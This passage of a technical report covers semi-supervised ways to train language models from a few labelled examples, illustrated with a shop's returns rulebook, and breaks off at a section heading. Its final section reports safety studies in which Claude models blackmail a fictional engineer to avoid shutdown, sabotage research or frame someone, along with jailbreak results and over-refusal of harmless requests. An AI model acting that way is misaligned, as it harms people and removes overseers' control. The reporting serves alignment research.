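Here $t$ is the query, $L$ is the length of the answer $\tilde y$, and $r_k$ is its $k$-th token. A low $H$ means the model gave each token a high probability given the ones before it. In the paper's text, the cut-off comes from the labelled answers, but in its formula it comes from the unlabelled ones. The formula's cut-off keeps half of the answers even if nearly all of them are wrong.

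SemiEvol assumes that similar questions have similar answers and that confident answers are usually right. The first assumption could help or hurt with the sale kettle. If the three nearest cases are broken appliances, the examples show refunds and the student will probably offer one, whereas cases about sale goods show exchanges. Which cases are nearest may depend on how the customer happened to word the request.

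Luo and colleagues tested SemiEvol on seven datasets, with one labelled question for every three unlabelled ones. On tasks with their own conventions, most of the improvement came from the labels. On ConvFinQA, a set of questions about company finances, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.1% before training, 81.3% after fine-tuning on the labels alone, and 82.4% with SemiEvol. Across all seven datasets and two models, adding the unlabelled questions raised scores by 0 to 2.4 points over fine-tuning on the labels alone.

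Even that gain depended on the confidence filter. Without it, Llama scored 67.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same as after training on the labels alone. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it scored 49.0%, below the 49.8% from labels alone. The shop's task would be harder, because it has only about one marked case for every 17 unmarked ones.

### Training a small checker on the references

A model may need fewer examples to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones than to learn to write right answers. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this assumption.

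1. The student answers 200 labelled questions, giving its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program marks each response true or false by comparing the final answer with the reference.
3. A second copy of the same model trains on these marks. It learns to output "true" or "false" when given a question, the reasoning and the answer.
4. The student answers 100,000 unlabelled questions.
5. The classifier judges these responses. Among those it calls true, the developer keeps only the ones on which its output is most certain.
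6. The student trains on the kept responses and the original 200 questions.

Step 5 measures certainty by entropy. If the classifier gives probability $p(v)$ to each token $v$ in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, the entropy is

$$h(p) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Kato and colleagues kept roughly the 10% of responses with the lowest entropy.

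The student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and the test was 500 mathematics problems.

| Training data | Responses kept from unlabelled questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.2 |
| 200 labels | – | 26.6 |
| 200 labels and every unlabelled response | 100,000 | 25.6 |
| 200 labels and responses the classifier called true | 34,731 | 27.4 |
| 200 labels and the most certain of those | 2,911 | 30.1 |
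| 3,000 labels | – | 30.6 |

The method nearly matched the result of using 15 times as many labels, with under 3% of the unlabelled responses. But the experiment is small, and the gain over 200 labels alone was about 17 of the 500 test problems. In a second experiment, Llama-3-8B wrote short programs to answer questions about images. Accuracy was 51.8% with 200 labels, 54.1% with the method and 54.5% with 2,000 labels. Both experiments also used more than 200 labels in total. Kato and colleagues needed another 500 marked mathematics problems and 891 marked image questions to decide when to stop training and where to set the cut-off.

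Filtering by the probability of the classifier's verdict barely improved the accepted answers, whereas filtering by entropy improved them sharply once only the top tenth remained. This is a little surprising, because both measures would rank the accepted responses in the same order if the classifier assigned probability only to "true" and "false". The difference has to come from the rest of the vocabulary, which the entropy includes.

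For the shop, eight answers to each of the 60 marked cases would give 480 examples marked true or false. That is more than 200, but the examples cover only 60 requests. If the reference contains only the decision, the classifier also learns to accept a correct decision based on the wrong clause.

### Matching the course of learning

Similar mathematics problems can have unrelated answers, so the nearest labelled question is little help in checking an answer. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore compare how the student's answers change during training. They assume that when the student is really learning to solve an unlabelled question, its success on that question changes in the same way as its success on the labelled ones.

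In each epoch, which is one pass through the training questions, the student answers every question eight times. For a labelled question, the pass rate $P$ is the share of answers that match the reference. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that match the most common answer. After $t$ epochs, each question has a trajectory $\mathbf{T} = [P^{(1)}, \dots, P^{(t)}]$. The method averages the trajectories of all the labelled questions to get $\bar{\mathbf{T}}$ and compares each unlabelled question $u$ with this average by cosine similarity:

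$$\mathrm{TCS}(u) = \frac{\mathbf{T}_u \cdot \bar{\mathbf{T}}}{\lVert \mathbf{T}_u \rVert\, \lVert \bar{\mathbf{T}} \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two trajectories have the same shape. A question enters training if its similarity is in the top 10% or reaches a fixed threshold (0.4 in the main experiments), and its trajectory then joins the average. For roughly the first eight epochs, only the labelled questions update the student, because early votes are unreliable. Once a question has entered training, answers to it score 1 if they match the majority answer, as in Shafayat and colleagues' method.

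Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems. It averaged 45.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 45.5% for a model trained on 45,000 labelled problems. They therefore claim to match full supervision with 10% of the labels. The fully labelled model was ahead on two of the benchmarks, although they claim in the abstract to win on every one. Training on the 4,000 labelled problems alone gave 43.1%, so the unlabelled problems added 2.5 points. Yang and colleagues also relate the result to earlier evidence that many passes over a small dataset can beat fewer passes over a large one.

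In experiments with 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, the result depended on which unlabelled problems were added. Training on the labelled problems alone gave 39.4%. Adding all the unlabelled problems with majority-vote scores gave 39.2%, while adding only those that passed the matching rule gave 42.6%. When every method kept 30% of the unlabelled problems, random choice gave 39.7%, choice by the student's certainty 40.5% and choice by trajectory 41.8%.

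The average in the formula matters too. When Yang and colleagues compared each unlabelled problem with only the most similar labelled one, accuracy fell back to 39.4%. They explain that easy, medium and hard problems can each resemble some labelled problem, so this version filters out very little.

### Adding a judge's score to the labelled rewards

Distillation trains a small model with the help of a larger one. In the version by Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, the larger model acts as a judge for the unlabelled questions. It reads the student's reasoning and must answer "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities of these two words:

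$$u = \frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}, \qquad s = \begin{cases} \sigma(u) & \text{if } \sigma(u) \ge a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns $u$ into a number between 0 and 1, $\tau$ controls how sharply the score changes, and $a$ is a cut-off for low scores. With $\tau = 1$, a judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2 produces a score of 0.75. The score takes one step of computation and gives more information than a "Yes" or "No" alone, because an uncertain "Yes" scores lower than a confident one.

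On the labelled questions, a program compares the final answer with the reference. In the grade-school experiments, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong but readable one 0.1 and an unreadable one 0. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}}, \qquad \lambda + \mu = 1$$

Some runs added a third term from a checker trained on labelled answers. For competition problems, the judge had a weight of 0.9 and the labels 0.1.

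This method assumes that the judge can recognise good reasoning without a reference. Before training, Shen and colleagues gave candidate judges pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect. On grade-school problems from GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored the correct one higher in 88.0% of pairs. The references affect the student directly, through the questions they belong to, and have no influence on the judge.

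### What the references add

Yang et al. and Shen et al. each trained models without labelled rewards, with only labelled rewards, and with both. The unlabelled score comes from a majority vote in the first row below and from the judge in the other rows. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Student and test | Unlabelled only | Labelled only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests (Yang and colleagues) | 38.2 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
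| Qwen3-0.6B, average of three AIME competitions (Shen and colleagues) | 15.6 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| Galactica-125M, GSM8K (Shen and colleagues) | 33.1 | 30.5 | 35.1 |
| Galactica-125M, SVAMP (Shen and colleagues) | 44.5 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
| CodeGen-350M, SVAMP (Shen and colleagues) | collapsed | 41.4 | 41.8 |

Combining labelled and unlabelled problems worked best in every row. In the first row, 1,000 labelled problems did slightly better than majority votes on 45,000 unlabelled ones. With a capable judge, however, the unlabelled questions usually contributed more than the labels.

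The references provide a standard for scoring that doesn't come from the student or the judge. A student that drifts towards confident wrong answers loses points on the labelled questions, whereas it would not if training rewarded only agreement. Labelled rewards also made training more stable. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, three of Shen and colleagues' four runs without labelled rewards collapsed, while none of the six runs that combined labelled rewards with other scores did.

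*Self-Verified Distillation* also reports results for Qwen3-0.6B on the 2026 AIME, one of the three competitions in the table, which allows a rough comparison. Its method, which uses no references, raised the model's score by 3.0 points, from 9.7% to 12.7%. Shen and colleagues' combination, which used a larger model as its judge, raised the score by 3.7 points, from 11.5% to 15.2%. A developer with a strong model may therefore get much of the improvement without references. A strong judge with the rulebook in its prompt may also help the shop more than any method that spreads 60 labels over 1,000 questions.

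### Clauses that no reference covers

The shop's one-page rulebook has 12 clauses, and the 60 marked cases involve only 8 of them. The other four cover gifts, made-to-order goods, delivery charges and multi-buy offers. The student has the whole page in its prompt when it proposes answers, so it may apply all four correctly, but the check results could be just as good if it did not.

Suppose the multi-buy clause states only that refunds take account of the lost discount. A customer bought two saucepans in a two-for-£30 offer and returns one, unused, after ten days. A single saucepan costs £20, so the staff would refund £10, the £30 paid minus the full price of the saucepan the customer keeps. In all eight answers, the student offers £15, half of what the customer paid. Each route would probably handle this as follows.

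- **Majority vote:** All eight answers agree, so £15 becomes the pseudo-label.
- **Three-stage self-check:** The answer fits the question and contains no obvious error, and the model that checks it reads the clause as it did when it wrote the answer.
- **SemiEvol:** The three nearest marked cases are unused goods returned within 30 days, where customers got back what they had paid. These examples support £15 and make the student more confident in it.
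- **Trained classifier:** It has seen many correct answers of this form and no multi-buy returns, so it outputs "true" with low entropy.
- **TraPO:** The most common answer has a share of 100% in every epoch. If the average pass rate on the labelled cases rises from 50% to 90% in equal steps over five epochs, the similarity is 0.98, far above the threshold. Cosine similarity ignores the level of a trajectory, so a steady share of 30% would also score 0.98.
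- **Judge with labelled rewards:** A separate judge might read the clause as the staff do and give £15 a low score. It might equally well share the student's reading, and the labelled rewards cannot correct it, because none of them concerns a multi-buy return.

The first five routes fail on this clause, and the sixth succeeds only if the judge happens to read it the right way. A better threshold would not help. A second shop could have the same rulebook, the same 60 marked cases and the same customers, but staff who do refund £15 for the saucepan. Every similarity, vote and probability would be the same in both shops, because none of them depends on how staff decide a multi-buy return, but the student's answer would be right in only one. Confidence shows only that the student's reading is stable, and similarity shows only that the request resembles marked ones.

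A clearly worded clause is easier to check. If the page states that customers can return gifts only for store credit, a strong judge can compare the answer with the text. But the 60 cases don't measure how often the judge is right about gifts, and a checker's accuracy can change between sets of questions. Shen and colleagues tested a checker trained on GSM8K answers, and its accuracy on pairs of solutions fell from 87.5% on GSM8K to 80.5% on SVAMP. The untrained judge, Qwen3-8B, reached 93.0% on SVAMP.

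One of Yang and colleagues' experiments looks more encouraging. A student trained on 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other fields averaged 56.9% on three tests outside mathematics, compared with 57.8% when all 2,000 questions had labels. But those tests cover science and general knowledge. The model could have learned much of that before this training began, but it has had no chance to learn how this shop's staff treat a discounted saucepan.

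The uncovered clauses can also make the shop's error estimate far too low. In the earlier example, a checker with a false-accept rate of 10% passed 5,700 correct answers and 200 of the 2,000 wrong ones, so 3.4% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Suppose that 400 of the wrong answers fall under the four uncovered clauses and that all 400 pass. The checker then accepts 6,260 answers, of which 560, or 8.9%, are wrong. Its false-accept rate on the marked cases is still 10%, so the shop would still expect 3.4%.

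The remedy is to ask staff about the missing clauses. The methods above take the labelled set as given, whereas *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) chooses which unlabelled questions to have people label. The shop should start from its list of clauses rather than from the student's low-confidence answers, since the student is confident about the saucepan. Sorting requests by the clause the student cites would also miss some relevant ones, because a student that overlooks the multi-buy clause will cite the 30-day one. Searching customers' messages for words such as "gift" or "two for" is cruder but doesn't depend on the student.

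Even a reference for every clause would not settle the case of the kettle bought on sale, which depends on both the fault clause and the sale clause. Each of these two clauses has marked cases, but no marked case involves both. With 12 clauses, there are 66 such pairs to cover.

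## How do accepted answers become training data?

Suppose the checker has passed 5,900 of the shop's 8,000 sampled answers, and 200 of those 5,900 are wrong. Many of the accepted answers are near-copies of each other. For an unused toaster returned after ten days, the student approved a refund eight times in almost the same words. The developer has to choose which of the 5,900 to train on and decide whether the 2,100 rejected answers are useful.

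### Selecting the answers

Sampling more answers per question produces more distinct ones, but at a falling rate. In the school mathematics experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 1.74 distinct correct solutions per problem from 6 samples, 2.93 from 25 and 5.25 from 100. Training on all correct solutions, including duplicates, gave about the same accuracy as training on only the distinct ones but took much longer. A strong model that keeps producing the same solutions may need a higher sampling temperature. When Yuan and colleagues raised the temperature of the 33-billion-parameter model from 0.7 to 1.0, it produced slightly fewer correct solutions, but the number of distinct ones per problem rose from 2.78 to 4.77.

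Yuan and colleagues found duplicates by comparing lists of equations. The shop could instead count two answers as duplicates if they reach the same decision from the same clause and the same facts.

A cap then limits how many answers each question contributes. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, and kept at most 10 per problem. With a cap of four per question, the shop would have at most 4,000 training answers.

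Developers disagree about adding the annotated cases. Yuan and colleagues merged theirs into the training set, while Singh and colleagues left human-written solutions out because they may not be the best to learn from. If the shop keeps 20 of its 60 annotated cases as an audit set, the other 40 would make up about 1% of the training data, and the student would learn little from a bare "full refund". The shop would probably do better to have the student answer those 40 requests too and keep the answers that agree with the staff's decisions, which would be the most reliable examples in the set.

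### Taking the rulebook out of the prompt

After context distillation, whatever the rulebook contributed to an answer has to come from the model's weights. With the checker's verdict included, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid R,\, x)}\big[\, c(x, y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a customer's question, $R$ is the rulebook, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy of the model that writes the answers, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student being trained. The verdict $c(x,y)$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The input includes $R$ when $\pi_0$ writes an answer, but not when $\pi_\theta$ is trained on it.

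Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, used this objective without a checker, so their student trained on every answer. They tested an 11-billion-parameter model on ten language tasks, scoring its answers by their overlap with reference texts. The model scored 43.4 with the instructions in its prompt and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, recovering about three quarters of the difference.

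Their method can also strip out the reasoning, so the student learns to go straight to the final answer. The shop should keep the reasoning, since it wants the student to learn the clause and the facts. But it should remove phrases such as "according to the page above", which refer to a text the student will no longer see.

When a rulebook changes, the model has to be trained on the new rules. Snell and colleagues taught a model to link four numbers to four sets of instructions, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each set of instructions came only with its own kind of input, the model scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, because it had learned to recognise the input and ignore the number. With mixed inputs, it scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one, so the new links had replaced the old ones. If the shop cut its return window from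 30 days to 14, it would need plenty of training questions about returns between day 15 and day 30, because only those answers would change.

A newer version changes who writes the text. In the method of Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student writes an answer without the context. A fixed teacher that does see the context then gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student towards them:

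$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid R, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The new version corrects the student's own mistakes, whereas in the ordinary version the student only sees the teacher's text. On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% without the system prompt and 66.4% with it. Without the prompt, it reached 71.0% after ordinary context distillation and 76.3% after the new version. The two versions did equally well on a safety task, but the new one did less damage to other skills. A model that learned the safety prompt with the new version scored about 4 points higher on the medical questions than one trained the ordinary way.

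There is no checker in this method. If the teacher misreads a clause, it passes the misreading on at every token.

### Correcting the misreadings first

In *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) dealt with misreadings before distillation. Their method, rule distillation, has four steps.

1. The model answers a small set of questions with the rule in its prompt.
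2. People correct the wrong answers by hand.
3. The model trains briefly on the corrected set with the rule still in its prompt, and becomes the teacher.
4. A target model that does not see the rule trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, and also its internal activations in every layer.

They tried this on three rules with a 13-billion-parameter model of that period. The first rule defined a new arithmetic operation, $a + b + 1$. The second required the model to refuse harmful requests framed as role-play but to help with harmless ones. The third was the closest to a rulebook with exceptions. It required negative answers about a fictional president's environmental policies and positive answers about everything else the president did. The table gives results for the third rule with 64 training questions.

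| Training | Tested without the rule (%) | Tested with the rule in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 67.5 |
| Fine-tuning with the rule in the prompt | 49.4 | 90.0 |
| Fine-tuning without the rule | 70.3 | – |
| Rule distillation | 78.2 | – |

The second row shows why training has to remove the rule from the prompt if the model is to work without it. A model that always trains with the rule in the prompt gets better at reading it, but keeps almost none of that improvement when the rule is removed. The same row also has the best score in the table. A one-page rulebook takes up little space in the prompt, so the shop may do better to keep it there both during and after training. Distillation makes more sense for a rulebook of several hundred pages.

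The activations in step 4 were essential. On the arithmetic rule with 32 training questions, accuracy was 97.4% with them and 28.2% without. An ordinary propose-and-check loop trains only on the text of accepted answers, so it can't be relied on to do this well with so few questions.

Training on the safety rule with 64 questions raised the model's refusals of harmful requests from 2.0% to 91.0%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 97.0% to 73.8%. Each experiment taught only one rule and used as many validation questions as training questions, so a run with 64 training questions needed 128 in total. The shop, by contrast, has 60 marked cases for 12 clauses that interact.

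### Three uses of the same verdicts

In the earlier example of the kettle from the sale, if a judge accepts the student's three refund answers and rejects its five exchange answers, fine-tuning makes the refund answers more likely and doesn't use the exchange answers.

Preference training can form up to 15 pairs from the same eight answers. Its most common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes as a classification task: the model learns to make the preferred answer of each pair the more likely one. For an accepted answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

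$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is now the model before this training and $\beta$ controls how closely the student stays to it. Only the gap between the two answers counts. The loss can therefore fall while the accepted answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster.

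For RL, many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each answer's score $r_j$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores for the same question:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{s}$$

Because the judge accepted three of the eight answers, each refund answer gets a weight of +1.29 and each exchange answer gets −0.77. If the judge had accepted only one, that answer would have got +2.65, so an accepted answer counts for more when fewer are accepted. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

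The methods also differ in how they handle a checker's errors. When the checker rejects a correct answer, fine-tuning only loses an example, while preference training and RL push the student away from that answer. Of the shop's 2,100 rejected answers, 300 (one in seven) are correct. A shop with a mediocre checker therefore has good reason to start with plain fine-tuning.

With an exact checker, RL can do much better than fine-tuning on accepted answers. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO, an RL method, with such fine-tuning, using the same 73 problems and the same checker. Each problem asked a 4-billion-parameter model to filter and transform a range of integers, and a program compared the result with the known answer. The untrained model scored 67.3% on new problems, the fine-tuned one 66.9% and the GRPO one 77.8%, even though Chaudhry searched for better settings only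 for fine-tuning. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems. But the untrained model already solved 98% of a sample of the test problems when given 64 attempts, so GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

By contrast, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RAFT, which trains only on accepted answers, was competitive with GRPO, and that GRPO's main advantage came from discarding questions on which every answer was wrong. One difference is that Chaudhry's fine-tuning used a single batch of answers from the untrained model, while RAFT keeps sampling from the current one. But when Chaudhry resampled over three rounds, accuracy rose only to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. GRPO had sampled new answers 300 times, and it is unclear how much of the remaining gap more rounds would close. Both results come from tasks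 with known answers.

### Training the student to predict the verdicts

The verdicts can also be used to train the student to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a student solve mathematics problems while a program marked each solution against the reference. The student then saw a problem with one of its own solutions and earned a reward if its judgement of the solution matched the program's mark.

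Early in training most solutions are wrong and later most are right, so a student could do well by always giving the same verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore balanced every batch of marked solutions between correct and incorrect ones. They also spread each batch across many problems and dropped problems that the student never solved.

They compared this with ordinary RL on the solutions and with a schedule that alternated between the two. The figures are average percentage accuracy on six mathematics tests.

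| Student | Trained on solutions | Trained on verdicts | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

The students in the middle column surprisingly keep up with those in the first, even though they were never rewarded for solving a problem. The 7-billion-parameter student in the middle column also used about a quarter as many tokens per problem as its counterpart trained on solutions. Training on solutions improved judgement much less than training on verdicts did. When the smallest model judged another model's solutions, its accuracy was 45.6% before training, 46.0% after training on solutions and 62.3% after training on verdicts.

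Every problem in these experiments had a reference answer. The shop's 1,000 unmarked requests have none, so on those the student would learn to predict the checker's verdicts, including its mistakes. It could learn to predict the staff's verdicts only from the marked cases.

### Restarting or continuing

In each round after the first, the developer can train either the original model or the model from the previous round on the new accepted answers. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model each time to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on programming and found similar results on the kind of problem used in training, but the restarted model did substantially better on a separate set of programming problems.

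Restarting from the original model discards the weight changes from earlier rounds, so old mistakes can return only through the new data. But the new data must then cover everything the student should learn. If no answer about gifts passes in the second round, a restarted student will have learned no more about the gift clause than the original model had. RL, by contrast, always continues from the current model.

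Context distillation complicates the second round. The student has just learned to work without the rules in its context, but the developer may want to put them back while it proposes new answers. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task after on-policy distillation. In eight of them, restoring the context lowered the accuracy of a student that did well without it. Ordinary fine-tuning may have the same problem. The original model could keep writing the answers with the rules in context, although its reading of them would never improve. Ye and colleagues found that a fixed teacher worked better than one that changes with the student, by 56.8% to 50.0% on medical questions.

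### Why easy questions crowd out hard ones

If the student answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With eight samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is almost 100% for an easy question with $p = 0.8$ and about 34% for a hard one with $p = 0.05$. The easy question yields 6.4 correct answers on average and the hard one 0.4, a ratio of 16 to 1. Keeping at most four correct answers per question reduces the ratio to about 10 to 1, and even keeping at most one leaves it at 3 to 1. For the shop, the easy questions are about unused goods returned within a week. The hard ones are mostly requests to which two clauses apply, where rule adherence is most in doubt.

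In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of accepted solutions, which had no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems in its source. In one of Chaudhry's training sets, hard problems made up a third of the questions but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers.

RL has a milder form of the same difficulty. At $p = 0.05$, about two thirds of groups of eight answers contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. But in Chaudhry's 100-problem sets, each problem came up about 24 times during training, and one early success makes the next more likely.

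The most direct fix is to sample more solutions to hard questions. Tong and colleagues sampled solutions to each problem until 40 were correct. In a second version, they sampled until the number of correct solutions was proportional to the problem's difficulty, up to 192. With training sets of equal size, Llama-3-8B averaged 35.2% on six mathematics tests after ordinary filtering, 38.7% with the first version and 39.7% with the second. Two stronger models gained only about a point. Adding one solution for each hard problem barely helped. The project took about 150 million samples.

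*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) saves some of this compute by resampling only unsolved problems, with 2 attempts each at first, then 10, then 100. Difficulty changes as the student learns, so *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025) remeasures it during training.

Giving the student the correct answer as a hint, as Zelikman and colleagues did, takes fewer resources, but Singh and colleagues found that it produced many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. The shop can give such hints only for its marked cases. A member of staff or a stronger model can also rewrite a rejected answer, as people did in step 2 of rule distillation. This keeps most of the student's wording, but its effect on conduct under pressure may differ from its effect on correctness.

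More sampling works in mathematics because a matching program passes very few wrong answers, but the shop's checker passes 10% of them. For a request with $p = 0.05$, eight samples give on average 0.38 correct accepted answers and 0.76 wrong ones, so two thirds of the answers the student trains on for that request are wrong. A hundred samples would give about 5 correct accepted answers and 10 wrong ones, the same proportion. For its hardest requests, the shop would do better to have staff rewrite a few rejected answers than to sample hundreds more.

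## Does the loop make models keep to their rules?

Most of the results so far measure whether a trained student gives correct answers. The shop also needs to know whether the student still applies the rules when a customer threatens a bad review, or when a request falls under a clause that never came up in training. Fewer studies measure this kind of behaviour, and nearly all of them come from safety research, where the rules concern harmful requests, blackmail or unauthorised payments.

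### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught safety policies to its o1 reasoning model. OpenAI started with a model trained only to be helpful. It put the relevant policy in the prompt, had the model write its reasoning and an answer, and then removed the policy. It filtered the results with a reward model that was given the policy, and fine-tuned the model on what was left. It then trained the model with RL, using the same reward model to score the answers. This is a propose-and-check loop with context distillation. People wrote the policies, but the loop used no reference answers and no human labels on the model's answers.

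Earlier methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used written principles only to help produce training labels, so the model never learned the text of the principles. Deliberative alignment trains the model on reasoning that refers to the policy, which lets it recall the relevant part for each request. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) without refusing harmless requests. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 also reasoned at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy training.

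Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried the recipe on small open models. Seven reasoning models, rather than the students themselves, wrote the training answers with safety policies in view. Some of these teachers were smaller than their students. Llama Guard, a trained classifier, removed the harmful answers, and six students of up to 14 billion parameters trained on the rest. The students learned to reason about the policies but still gave harmful answers to some jailbreaks in three benchmarks. More capable teachers did not reliably produce safer students.

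These failures were inconsistent. For many of the prompts that had drawn a harmful answer, the student gave eight new answers and more than half were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang attributed the harmful answers to behavior left over from before training, because training had changed the student's internal activations less on those answers than on safe ones. They cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average by choosing whichever of eight answers least resembled the old model's behavior.

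Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity, by contrast, raised successful attacks by 8% to 32%. Perplexity ranks answers in the same order as SemiEvol's confidence measure, so a loop that keeps the student's most confident answers could do harm here, since those answers may be habits from before the training. One weakness of the study is that Llama Guard was both the filter and the judge, so harmful answers it failed to recognize would not show up in the results.

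### What a filter cannot add

A filter can only choose among the answers it receives. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much this limit matters. Anthropic's tests had shown that Claude models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. The paper's main measure was the average result on three "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

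The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test and respond to them. An LLM judge kept the responses in which the model did not misbehave. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right behaviour. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary RL training worked even less well.

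The researchers then kept the judge and changed how the model wrote its responses. They added an instruction to, for example, work openly, keep to established rules, and object to an unjust rule but leave the decision to people. They removed this instruction before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

Both sets of transcripts had passed the same check, so the difference must lie in the responses. With the instruction, the model more often explained why it would not take the unethical option, instead of ignoring that option and carrying on with its task.

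Suppose a customer has used a working toaster for a week and threatens to leave a bad review unless the shop gives a refund. One answer politely refuses and offers other help. Another explains that the toaster is used and has no fault, so neither the 30-day clause nor the fault clause covers it, and that a review would not change this. A judge that looks only at the decision would accept both answers. If the honeypot result also applies here, the second answer is much better training data.

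The shop's student has the rulebook in its prompt when it proposes answers, so its loop looks more like the 3% version than the 15% one. But an instruction at that step may not be enough. Kutasov and colleagues also built a dataset called "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. They made it roughly as follows.

1. Claude drafts a request that relates to one part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.
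2. Claude rewrites the request to make it more realistic.
3. Claude answers, with an added instruction that includes a relevant part of the constitution.
4. A new instance of Claude reads the exchange with that part in view and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. Leaving out step 2 raised the misbehaviour rate to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Leaving out step 4 raised it to 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%, even though Claude had still written those answers with part of the constitution in its prompt.

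Filtering removes bad answers but doesn't improve the ones that remain. In these experiments, almost all of the improvement came from changing the answers, either with a better instruction or by rewriting them. The judge may still have helped, since it was also in use when the instruction brought the rate down to 3%. This is a reason for the shop to have a strong model rewrite accepted answers with the relevant clause in view, and then to check them again, because a rewrite can introduce a misreading.

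The tests also differed in how closely they resembled the training data. The honeypot transcripts were very similar to the honeypot tests, and training on them did not improve results on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such transcripts, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the advice data, which is very different from the honeypots, improved results on the broader assessment. If the shop trains on threats of bad reviews, it should test with some other kind of pressure.

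Anthropic also trains its production models on data of this kind. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude itself uses the document to construct training data, including responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses. The company also warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document.

### Training on the violations

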